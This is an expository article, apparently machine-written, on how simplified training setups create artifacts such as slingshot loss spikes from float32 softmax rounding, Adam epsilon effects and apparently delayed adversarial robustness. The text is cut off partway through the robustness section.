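# Artifacts that simplified training setups create rather than reveal

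## What a simplified training setup is and when a result counts as an artifact

Much of what researchers know about how neural networks learn comes from simplified setups, which are training experiments made deliberately small or clean so that researchers can run them often or analyze them fully. Some behaviors in these experiments are produced by a single choice in the setup, such as a rounding rule or a tiny dataset, and disappear when a researcher changes that choice. Such a behavior is an artifact if the original report presented it as a general property of learning.

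A standard toy problem starts from a modular operation, such as addition modulo 97, in which 90 + 10 gives 3. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. A researcher trains a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on half of them and tests it on the other half. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) set this pattern with a two-layer network of about 400,000 parameters. Later studies often simplified it further. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) used a one-layer network without normalization and a weight decay of 1.0. Each update used the whole training set, and training ran for up to 300,000 updates, so the network went through the same examples up to 300,000 times.

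Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, differs from a simplified setup. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes the pretraining of a network with 7 billion parameters. The network made a single pass over a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), in batches of 4.2 million, for about 1.4 million updates. The developers raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 updates and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak. They also put normalization in every layer to keep the signals inside the network at a steady size.

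Researchers simplify because a small run takes little compute, is quick to repeat, and sometimes allows exact calculation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the hydrogen atom in physics, which also allows exact calculation.

### The parts of a training run

For each entry in the modular table the network outputs 97 numbers, one per possible answer. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

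pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. A network that gives all 97 answers equal probability has a loss of log 97, about 4.57, and one that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. Training loss is the average over the examples used to update the network. Test accuracy is the share of held-back examples on which the correct answer has the highest logit.

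Once a network gets every training example right, its training accuracy can't improve, but doubling all its logits would still lower the loss. The logits can therefore keep growing long after the network has fitted its data, and toy runs, which make many thousands of passes over the data, leave plenty of time for this.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An update moves the weights against the gradient, and the learning rate scales the size of the move. Full-batch training computes each update from the whole training set, while mini-batch training uses a small random sample of it. An epoch is one pass over the training set. Power and colleagues used mini-batches of 512 by default and full batch only as a variant. With mini-batches of that size, training on half of the table takes about nine updates per epoch, so their usual budget of 100,000 updates is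 roughly 11,000 epochs. Single-pass training, by contrast, uses each example about once.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, writes out the usual form:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay coefficient and u the optimizer's proposed change. With the common toy values η = 0.001 and λ = 1.0, a weight with no gradient opposing the decay halves in about 700 updates. Apte lists three recent large open models (GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with λ at about 0.1. Two of them peak at a learning rate of 0.0002, where the same halving takes about 35,000 updates. Weight decay therefore acts about fifty times faster in the toy run, although its coefficient is only ten times larger.

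The seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In modular arithmetic it usually also determines which entries go into the training half. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) repeats each configuration with ten seeds, more than is typical in this literature, where three is common.

### One Adam step, and one number that disappears

Most of the toy runs use Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. For a gradient g at update t:

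mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, with m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The constant ε is called Adam's epsilon. AdamW adds the weight decay term above to this rule.

Suppose the first gradient is 0.02, with η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and Adam's epsilon at its usual 10⁻⁸. Then m₁ = 0.002, which bias correction raises to 0.02, and v₁ = 0.0000004, which it raises to 0.0004. The square root of 0.0004 is also 0.02, so the ratio of the corrected m₁ to this root is almost exactly 1, and the weight moves by 0.001, just as far as it would with a gradient of 20.

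Very small gradients are the exception. With a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ the denominator is nearly all epsilon, and the weight moves by only about 0.00001. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), whose toy runs use 40% of the modular table, keeps the usual 10⁻⁸. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on a large Chinese language model, sets the constant at 10⁻²⁰, at which the same tiny gradient would produce a full step of 0.001. (Adam handles only a minority of that model's parameters. For most weight matrices the developers use Muon, a newer optimizer.)

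Computers also round. The format float32 keeps 24 bits of precision, float64 keeps 53 and bf16 keeps 8. Take a network choosing between two answers, with the correct logit 17 above the other. Software normally subtracts the largest logit before exponentiating, so the total in the softmax becomes

1 + e⁻¹⁷ = 1 + 0.0000000414

The next number above 1 that float32 can hold is about 1.00000012, so adding a small enough term to 1 gives exactly 1. The loss, which is the logarithm of this sum, is then computed as exactly zero, although its true value is small and positive. Float64 is precise enough to keep the term. In bf16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so even far larger terms are lost. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that in float32 the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero once the gap between the logits exceeds about 16.6, a failure called softmax collapse.

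With this vocabulary it is possible to list the choices on which the disputed results depend.

| Choice | Typical toy run | Large pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding size (numbers per token) | 128 | 4,096 in the smaller *Olmo 3* model, 5,120 in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Batch size | 512 examples, or the whole training set | 4.2 million to 100.6 million tokens |
| Weight decay | 1.0 | about 0.1 |
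| Data fraction | 40% or 50% of all the examples there are | a sample of text, which has no complete table |
| Precision | float32, the software default | bf16 in *Olmo 3* |
| Adam's epsilon | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Learning rate | 0.001, mostly constant | peak of 0.0002 to 0.0006, with warmup and decay |

Simon and colleagues divide a deep learning system into architecture, data, task and learning rule. Numerical precision fits none of the four, because textbook equations use exact arithmetic. That may be one reason rounding is easy to overlook as a possible cause of artifacts.

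### Changing one choice and holding the rest

A behavior is an artifact of the setup if it disappears when the experiment is rerun with one choice changed and everything else held fixed. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) provides a clean example. Late in training, some small networks show slingshots, which are recurring spikes in the loss. The spikes disappear when only the logits and the loss are computed in float64, so they are an artifact of numerical precision, even though they look like a property of optimization.

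A result is an artifact only if it depends on the setup, it was reported as a claim about learning in general, and the changed setting is one that the claim covered. Dependence alone is not enough, because setting the learning rate to zero makes every behavior disappear, yet nobody would call learning an artifact of the learning rate. Nor is dependence on the setup a defect in itself. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer affects which solution a network reaches, not only how fast it gets there.

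It is hard to change one part of a training setup and hold the rest fixed. As *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out, AdamW applies weight decay once per update, so changing the batch size also changes how much decay a run accumulates. On half of the modular table, going from full batch to batches of 512 multiplies the decay per epoch by about nine. A researcher can hold the number of updates constant, but then the number of epochs changes. Batch size therefore can't be varied alone, and the reader has to check which quantity the researcher held constant.

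A behavior that seems absent from a simplified setup may also just need longer training. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) varied weight decay in small transformers and recorded when they grokked, meaning when they reached good test accuracy long after fitting their training data. Grokking took about 13,000 updates at weight decay 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1, and it did not happen within the training budget at zero. The best-known run of Power and colleagues did grok without weight decay, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after close to a million updates. The two studies used different tasks and networks, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that failing to see grokking in such a sweep doesn't rule it out with a larger budget.

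Results also vary with the random seed. At weight decay 1.0, the onset of grokking had a standard deviation of more than 2,600 updates across three seeds. Someone who compared one run of each setup could easily attribute a difference to the change in setup when it came from the seed. The freedom to pick among such comparisons after seeing the results is an example of what methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom.

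### How the test can come out

In some cases the behavior was an error of arithmetic or measurement. Slingshots come from rounding error, since they disappear when the loss is computed with more exact arithmetic. Accuracy can mislead even without rounding error. It measures only whether the correct logit is the largest, so steady improvement in the logits can look like a sudden jump. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) cites earlier work on this effect in grokking, where loss curves are often less striking than accuracy curves.

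In other cases, the behavior is real but occurs only in particular settings. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, two classes at a time, and measured how much it forgot of the earlier pairs. Its accuracy on them fell much more sharply with Adam than with Shampoo, an optimizer that takes some account of how weights interact, and lowering Adam's learning rate did not help. Both results are valid, but a researcher who had tried only Adam and reported how badly neural networks forget would have mistaken an effect of the optimizer for a general property of networks.

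A behavior can also survive in a changed form. Lowering weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 made grokking occur about seven times later but did not prevent it. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, repairing the rounding problem eliminated the slingshots but not grokking, which occurred sooner on all five seeds. By the definition above, a behavior that survives is not an artifact, though its reported timing or size may be.

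### Artifacts and large models

An artifact is a behavior that a choice in the training setup produces, and it can also appear in large models, because their developers make choices too. The Olmo 3 developers trained in bf16, a coarser format than the float32 of the toy runs. *Grokking or Glitching?* lists several instabilities that other researchers have traced to low precision in pretraining, including rounding errors that build up in Flash Attention, a fast implementation of the transformer's attention step. Repeated data also occurs outside toy setups. The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash developers assign epoch counts to parts of their corpus, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* studies multi-pass training of language models. Whether a toy artifact appears in a large run depends on whether that run meets the condition that produced it, so it has to be checked case by case.

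A behavior is not an artifact just because it is rare in large models. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking and two other much-studied phenomena are "edge cases" that seldom appear in practical applications. They may well be right, but a behavior can be rare in practice and still hold up under every reasonable change to the small setup in which researchers found it. Simon and colleagues expect even a successful theory of deep learning to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people use.

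## Periodic loss spikes that come from rounding in the loss function

Slingshots are recurring late-training loss spikes that disappear once the loss is computed in float64. They were first reported as a finding about optimizers. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak, Littwin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on division modulo 97, using Adam, no weight decay and mini-batches of 512. The network fitted its training data, half of all the examples, within about 300 updates. Long afterwards, the norm (overall size) of the last layer's weights began to cycle. It grew quickly while the loss stayed near zero, then the loss spiked, and the norm stayed level until it began to grow again. The outputs of the earlier layers barely changed while the norm grew, then changed abruptly around the spike.

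The same cycle appeared in vision transformers, convolutional networks and even networks with no nonlinearity, on both image and arithmetic tasks. It occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, which all divide by a running estimate of gradient size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which has no such division, produced neither the cycle nor grokking, even in runs of 1.5 million updates. Without weight decay, grokking occurred almost exclusively with slingshots. Thilak and colleagues concluded that adaptive optimizers have a "surprising and useful inductive bias" late in training, meaning a built-in tendency toward solutions that generalize.

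They said they had no satisfactory theory of the spikes, but suggested that the norm might grow until the loss surface curves so steeply that the optimizer throws the weights somewhere else. Curvature along the direction of the update did peak around each spike. They also found that raising Adam's epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ removed the spikes, but the model then showed no sign of generalization in 500,000 updates.

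A hint of the real cause came a year later, when an appendix to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reported that lowering the precision of the loss calculation was enough to produce slingshots in a one-layer transformer. Many of the study's one-layer networks grokked without slingshots, so grokking did not require the spikes when training used weight decay or similar regularization.

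Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, then identified the rounding error and named it softmax collapse. They trained a small fully connected network on addition modulo 113, full-batch and without weight decay, and at every epoch counted the training examples on which the error occurred. Test accuracy stopped improving when the collapse set in, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. As a check, they took a network that was still generalizing and removed the correct answers' gradients from epoch 6,000 onward. It also stopped improving at that point. They left open whether softmax collapse also caused slingshots.

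### Why the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero

Let z be the logits and t the correct answer. The logit margin m measures how far the correct logit stands above all the others combined:

m = zₜ − log Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(zⱼ)

With two possible answers, m is the correct answer's logit minus the other answer's logit. The probability of the correct answer is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

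In a format with b bits of precision, the gap between 1 and the next number is 2¹⁻ᵇ, and adding anything smaller than half that gap to 1 gives back 1. The term e⁻ᵐ therefore vanishes once e⁻ᵐ < 2⁻ᵇ, or m > b log 2, a threshold Maaz (2026) derives in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The threshold is about 5.5 for bf16, 16.6 for float32 and 36.7 for float64. In bf16, a network reaches it when it gives the correct answer a probability of only 99.6%. Prieto and colleagues use the whole gap instead of half, which gives about 16 for float32.

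The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit is p − 1, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The gradient for each wrong logit is that answer's probability. All the probabilities sum to 1, so in exact arithmetic the gradients sum to zero. Past the threshold, the computer rounds p to exactly 1, so the correct answer's gradient becomes 0. The wrong answers' gradients stay nonzero because computing them never involves adding a tiny number to 1, and floating-point formats can represent much smaller differences near 0 than near 1.

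*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* gives an example with logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first answer is correct. The margin is about 17.3, just past the float32 threshold. The true gradients are about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸, +1.5 × 10⁻⁸ and +1.5 × 10⁻⁸, but standard float32 code computes the first as 0. Updates therefore keep lowering the wrong logits without raising the right one. Float64 only postpones the problem. Maaz found a float64 failure at logits of 0 and 37, using a tool that generates random inputs and checks whether the gradients sum to zero.

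Computers can also lose small numbers through underflow, in which a value too close to zero becomes zero. In float32, this affects a wrong answer once its logit is about 103 below the largest. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026), which studies robustness to attack that emerges late in training, treats the two errors as separate types of softmax collapse. Underflow does not cause slingshots, since the spikes persisted when *Grokking or Glitching?* kept every logit within 100 of the largest.

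### From a missing gradient to a spike

*Grokking or Glitching?*, published in May 2026, explained the missing step. The last layer has one weight vector per answer, and each logit is the dot product of that vector with the features, which are the previous layer's outputs. The gradient for each weight vector is its logit's gradient times the features. If the logit gradients sum to zero, the weight vectors' gradients do too, so the average of the weight vectors, W, doesn't change.

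After softmax collapse the gradients sum to r, the total probability left on the wrong answers. The average weight vector then drifts away from the average feature vector μ. With K answers and learning rate η, each update changes it by

ΔW = −(ηr/K) μ

Once W is no longer zero, the gradient that flows back into the features has a part along W, which gives

Δμ = −ηr W

Each vector now pushes the other further in the direction opposite to its own. Solving the pair of equations shows that W and μ point opposite ways and that both grow in length by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per update. The paper calls this feedback loop numerical feature inflation.

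The proof assumes balanced classes, features that cluster tightly by class, and an r that hardly changes. It also describes plain gradient descent, where the loop is extremely slow. With ten answers, a learning rate of 0.001 and r at 6 × 10⁻⁸ (roughly the float32 threshold), the vectors would need about 37 billion updates to double. With Adam, when gradients fall far below epsilon, the division multiplies the learning rate by up to 10⁸, from 0.001 to 100,000, and by the same formula the vectors double in fewer than 400 updates. This is only a rough check, but it fits with the absence of slingshots in the SGD runs.

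Growth alone doesn't produce a spike. Examples close to being misclassified have the largest r, so their features move fastest along the common direction, and eventually the margin of some of them falls back below the threshold. Their correct-answer gradient then jumps from exactly zero to more than 10⁻⁷. By this time Adam's running averages have adjusted to gradients of around 3 × 10⁻⁹. With a learning rate of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the next update works out as follows:

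averaged gradient: 0.9 × 3×10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 1.19×10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.46×10⁻⁸

root of the averaged square: √(0.95 × (3×10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19×10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7×10⁻⁸

update: 0.001 × 1.46×10⁻⁸ / (2.7×10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4×10⁻⁴

In the measured runs, last-layer updates averaged about 10⁻⁵ before a spike. At the spike, they clustered tightly around +4 × 10⁻⁴ and −4 × 10⁻⁴. Changing so many weights by that much at once returns the predictions to roughly chance level. The larger gradients then raise Adam's denominator again, training recovers, and the cycle can repeat.

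The estimate matches the spike closely but is less accurate for the calm period before it. With a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹, the same formula gives an update of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, more than twenty times the measured value. Perhaps the real gradients kept changing sign, which would make them cancel in the first average but not in the second. Either way, the calculation explains the size of the spike better than it explains the fortyfold jump.

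### Changing one part at a time

The best evidence comes from interventions. The float64 result shows that rounding in the loss is necessary for the spikes, because the weights stayed in float32. The other experiments in *Grokking or Glitching?* test the steps between the rounding and the spikes.

One fix keeps float32 and subtracts the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient, so that the gradients sum to zero again. This zero-sum projection restores only a small part of the correct answer's lost gradient, yet the spikes disappear. The imbalance between the gradients therefore seems to matter more than the correct answer's lost gradient.

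Batch normalization placed directly before the last layer also works, as the theory predicts, because it subtracts the average feature vector, which breaks the loop. Thilak and colleagues had seen slingshots in a network with batch normalization, but that network used it inside the convolutional layers, and later layers brought the average back. Layer normalization, which rescales each example separately and does not remove the common direction, made the spikes come sooner.

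Two experiments examined the size of the step. Raising Adam's epsilon to 10⁻⁶ made spikes rarer, and raising it to 10⁻⁵, which caps the effective learning rate at 100, eliminated them. In the second experiment, the researchers waited until the training loss was exactly zero, then replaced Adam with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 100,000. The spike arrived at about the same epoch as it did under Adam, but the run never recovered because gradient descent can't shorten its step afterwards. Adaptive optimizers are therefore not special in the way the 2022 study suggested. Adam provides the enormous step, and because it can then shorten that step, the spikes recur instead of ending the run.

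On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, slingshots occurred in all 20 runs of four architectures (five seeds each), but not in ResNet18, a convolutional network with shortcut connections. The proposed explanation is that the leftover probability r keeps falling quickly in ResNet18, so the loop never reaches exponential growth. This fits the theory but was proposed after the fact. A stronger test would be to slow the fall of r in ResNet18 and see whether spikes appear. Spikes do not require a small dataset, since they occurred in full-batch runs on 200 images, on all 50,000, and on sizes in between.

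The curvature peaks may well be a consequence of the spikes, since curvature is no longer negligible once the predictions are back at chance. The float64 run is evidence that curvature doesn't cause the spikes, because it keeps the same optimizer and mathematical loss surface but has no spikes. *Grokking or Glitching?* also includes a proof that under cross-entropy the sharpness of the loss tends to zero as the predictions approach the labels, which should make late training stable. The proof is much weaker evidence, because Adam's stability depends on the curvature after division by Adam's denominator, which is also shrinking.

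Because Thilak and colleagues had presented slingshots as a general property of adaptive optimizers, they meet the full definition of an artifact.

### Repairing the loss function

Prieto and colleagues had proposed a replacement for softmax called StableMax. Instead of exponentiating each logit x, it uses

s(x) = x + 1 for x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) for x < 0

before dividing by the total. This function grows much more slowly than an exponential, so the small terms do not get lost beside the large one. With it, their networks grokked without weight decay on 40% of the addition table, where ordinary softmax had left them at chance. As a diagnostic this is convincing, but StableMax is a different loss function, and a costly one elsewhere. It lowered a ResNet18's accuracy on the ImageNet image dataset from 69.3% to 65.9%. For a small GPT-2 language model on Wikipedia text, the share of predictions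 with the right token among the top five fell from 60.5% to 51.9%.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, by three Google DeepMind researchers, followed in October 2026. It keeps the loss and its gradient mathematically the same but changes how the code computes them. The repaired code sums the exponentials of the wrong answers separately and passes the total S to a standard library function that computes log(1 + S) accurately even when S is tiny. It then computes the gradient of the correct logit as minus the sum of the other logits' gradients.

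(The first published version of the code had a bug of its own. Maaz found that it returned invalid gradients when every logit but one was minus infinity, which happens routinely in the attention step of language models. The erratum blames "an over-eager agent" that had simplified the code for publication, and adds that the experiments ran on a correct version.)

The DeepMind researchers compared the remedies on addition modulo 31 with a weight decay of 1.0. The table gives mean test accuracy (%) in float32 over three to five seeds.

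| Loss function | Adam's epsilon 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 94.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Repaired cross-entropy | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| Zero-sum projection | 97.9 | 48.9 | 49.3 |
| StableMax | 97.3 | 95.6 | 97.3 |

Results for the standard loss have standard deviations of around 5 points, so its difference from StableMax means little. The zero-sum projection's failure at small values of Adam's epsilon is far too large to be noise. The projection fails there because it returns only 1/31 of the missing gradient to the correct logit, and the margin stalls near 19.

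The same study explains why ordinary settings run into the float32 threshold in the first place. With weight decay, the margin stops growing when Adam's push on each weight balances the decay. At that point both of Adam's running averages have settled on the current gradient g, so for a weight w, with λ the weight decay coefficient and ε Adam's epsilon,

g / (|g| + ε) = −λw

As the margin grows, g shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵐ. While |g| is much larger than ε, the left side stays close to 1 in size, and Adam pushes as hard as ever. Once |g| drops below ε, the push fades and weight decay catches up. The margin therefore levels off near the point where e⁻ᵐ equals ε:

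m* ≈ log(1/ε)

For Adam's default epsilon of 10⁻⁸, this gives 18.4, slightly above the float32 threshold of 16.6. Raising epsilon to 10⁻⁷ lowers the value to 16.1, slightly below the threshold, and the standard loss settles without spiking. Slingshots in these runs therefore depend on two unrelated defaults, float32 precision and Adam's epsilon.

With the repaired loss, the measured margins at the three settings in the table were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8, against predictions of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The third margin is just past the float64 threshold, and at that setting the standard loss fell short of its predicted margin even in float64.

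The formula holds only with weight decay. Without it, the margins kept growing past log(1/ε) because nothing balanced Adam's updates. The formula therefore can't explain the original slingshots, which occurred without weight decay. In those runs, a larger Adam epsilon more likely helped by limiting the step size.

### Do the spikes help a network generalize?

Thilak and colleagues had good reason to think so, because networks with slingshots tended to generalize better across their arithmetic tasks, and the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually came after the first slingshot. *Grokking or Glitching?* likewise reports that test accuracy on modular division rose with each spike, reaching 100% after 500,000 updates. It interprets the spikes as pushing the network out of its current solution and letting it find a better one.

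However, the comparison in the 2022 study is confounded because it removed slingshots by raising Adam's epsilon, which also shrinks every late update. Prieto and colleagues found that too large an epsilon can stop grokking on its own, before softmax collapse occurs. The networks without slingshots may therefore have failed to generalize because they had nearly stopped learning.

The repaired loss removes the spikes without that side effect, and in the DeepMind experiments the spikes hurt test accuracy. With weight decay, the repaired loss raised test accuracy on addition modulo 31 from 94% to 100%. The damage was larger on a² + b² modulo 97, in a network with neither weight decay nor layer normalization. The two losses gave the same results up to a test accuracy of 61%. Around update 1,250, a spike cut the standard run's accuracy to 23%, while the repaired run went on to reach 85%. On a³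 + b, a spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%. The last two tasks used an Adam epsilon of 10⁻¹⁶, which permits much larger steps than the default, so a typical spike may do less damage.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* suggests that the spikes looked useful because they accidentally had the effect of lowering the learning rate, which often helps late in training. Each spike enlarges the weights. In a network with layer normalization before its output and no weight decay, enlarging the weights before the normalization leaves the logits unchanged, but a step of a given size then changes those weights proportionally less.

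This explanation can't be complete, because the main division runs in *Grokking or Glitching?* used no layer normalization, and their accuracy still rose with each spike. Prieto and colleagues suggest that spikes could help by pulling a network out of softmax collapse, which may explain those runs. If so, the spikes are useful only because they interrupt a stall that rounding caused, and they would be unnecessary with the repaired loss. Nobody seems to have tested this by running the repaired loss on the same division task for the same 500,000 updates.

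### Mini-batches and a language model

Most training uses mini-batches and some weight decay, which both make slingshots less likely. Weight decay limits how large the logits grow. Mini-batch noise makes it unlikely that nearly all examples are past the threshold at once, and the examples that haven't passed it keep Adam's denominator from shrinking to almost nothing. However, Thilak and colleagues still saw slingshots with mini-batches of 512, both on arithmetic and on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

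The rounding error can also affect training without causing a visible spike. *Grokking or Glitching?* describes a convolutional network trained with batches of 256. After a million updates, about half the examples had a loss of exactly zero. The loss curve looked normal, but the logits and the average feature vector grew rapidly. Subtracting the average weight vector, or adding batch normalization before the last layer, slowed this growth considerably.

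Softmax collapse also occurs outside toy problems. The researchers trained a GPT-style language model with 110 million parameters on about 13 billion tokens of web text. In each batch of roughly 131,000 tokens, about 4,000 had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these came from fixed phrases, such as the "org" in "example.org".

Its effect there was the opposite of its effect in the toy runs. After 100,000 updates, the average logit was 183 with the loss in float32 and 498 with the loss in float64. The researchers think this happens because some tokens are far more common than others, which gives the last layer a large average weight vector even without rounding. This vector and the features then reinforce each other in the same direction. Rounding pushes the two in opposite directions, which slows their growth. This explanation is plausible but has had little testing, and the run used no weight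 decay, unlike most pretraining. The result does show that float64 may not stabilize a large model even if it stabilizes a small one.

The researchers also failed to reproduce an earlier report that the logits of language models can drift toward minus infinity at high learning rates, much as they do before a slingshot. They tried GPT-2 models with 19 million and 150 million parameters in two software frameworks. They suspect that the drift depends on one framework running on Google's own chips, or on details missing from the original description.

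The DeepMind researchers consider margins this extreme uncommon in standard large-scale training. The risk would grow if developers computed the loss in a coarser format such as bf16, where the threshold is only 5.5. The GPT run used bf16 for the rest of the network but kept its loss in float32.

### Adam spikes that are not rounding errors

Large training runs had loss spikes before researchers described slingshots, and most of those spikes probably have other causes. Molybog, Albert and colleagues studied four language models at Meta in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023). The largest, with 546 billion parameters, had prominent spikes, the 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no such spikes. Earlier, a team at Google had dealt with dozens of spikes by restarting training about 100 updates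 before each one and skipping a few hundred batches. The skipped batches did no harm when the team used them later, so bad data alone could not be the cause.

Molybog and colleagues attributed loss spikes to the Adam optimizer. In their theory, gradients at successive updates become correlated, and Adam's updates become large and almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. They also called the behavior an artifact, in this case of the optimizer, but acknowledged that confirming this would require a comparable run with a different optimizer.

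Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* that loss spikes can occur without softmax rounding. They used Adam to minimize ½θ², a function of one variable with constant curvature and no softmax. Gradient descent converges on this function at any learning rate below 2, but with Adam the loss spiked at much lower rates. As θ approaches zero, the gradient and Adam's denominator both shrink, and the effective step grows until it crosses a stability limit (2 divided by the learning rate, adjusted for Adam). The gradient then starts to rise, but the denominator keeps falling because it is a slow average. In one run, the step crossed the limit at update 782, but the denominator did not start rising until update 845, after the loss had spiked.

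The remedy is to lower β₂, which makes the average adapt faster. Bai and colleagues trained a 187-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens. Its loss spiked repeatedly at the default β₂ of 0.999 and less often at lower values. Their proofs cover only the one-variable case, and they note that in large models the shape of the loss surface probably contributes too.

Slingshots end in much the same way: the gradient returns while Adam's denominator is still small. The loss curves can look alike, and raising Adam's epsilon suppresses both kinds of spike. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising epsilon to 0.1. A spike's cause therefore can't be identified from its shape or from the fact that raising epsilon stops it.

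Changing the numerical precision helps distinguish spikes caused by rounding from those with other causes. *Grokking or Glitching?* describes a network only 20 units wide whose loss spiked both early and late in training. In float64, the late spikes disappeared, but the early ones, which occurred while the loss surface was still sharply curved, remained.

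## Robustness to attack that seems to appear late in training

Rounding in the loss can also mislead researchers who test a network's robustness by attacking it with adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person would barely notice but that make the network answer wrongly. In 2024 a team reported that ordinary networks become robust to such inputs if trained long enough. A second team repeated the experiments in 2026 and found that most of this robustness came from unstable training and an attack that had stopped working.

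### Why the attack needs a usable gradient

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, whereas PGD uses the gradient with respect to the input, which for an image shows how the loss changes with each pixel. The attacker chooses a radius, the most that any pixel may change, and repeats the step

x ← Proj(x + α · sign(∇ₓL))

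Here α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, and Proj moves any pixel beyond the radius back to the limit. In the 2026 experiments, pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the radius was 0.06, or about 15 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The step size was 0.0156, so four steps could take a pixel to its limit. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack.

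Because PGD uses only the gradient's sign at each pixel, a tiny gradient works as well as a large one. But a gradient of exactly zero has no sign and leaves the pixel unchanged. If that happens at every pixel, the attacked image is the original plus any random noise the attacker added at the start, and adversarial accuracy is close to ordinary test accuracy.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how this can happen with cross-entropy loss. If y is the correct answer, the gradient for the input is

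∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

When p_y rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, every term is zero. Croce and Hein attacked a published defense for CIFAR-10 images and found zero gradients at almost every pixel, so PGD had little effect. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of the network's answers, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

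Security researchers had known for years that a model can appear robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identified rounding and underflow as key reasons PGD with cross-entropy overestimates robustness.

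### The claim that long training makes networks robust

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024), Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with Adam and attacked it with PGD throughout training. Adversarial accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 updates and almost matched test accuracy by 200,000. In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, adversarial accuracy also began to rise at around 10,000 updates. They found the same pattern in other convolutional networks and in a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, where the attack altered the token embeddings. They named this pattern delayed robustness and classed it as a form of grokking because it appeared long after the networks had fitted their data.

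Their explanation was geometric. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Such a network divides its input space into regions, and within each region it computes a linear function plus a constant. At each border between regions, some neuron switches on or off.

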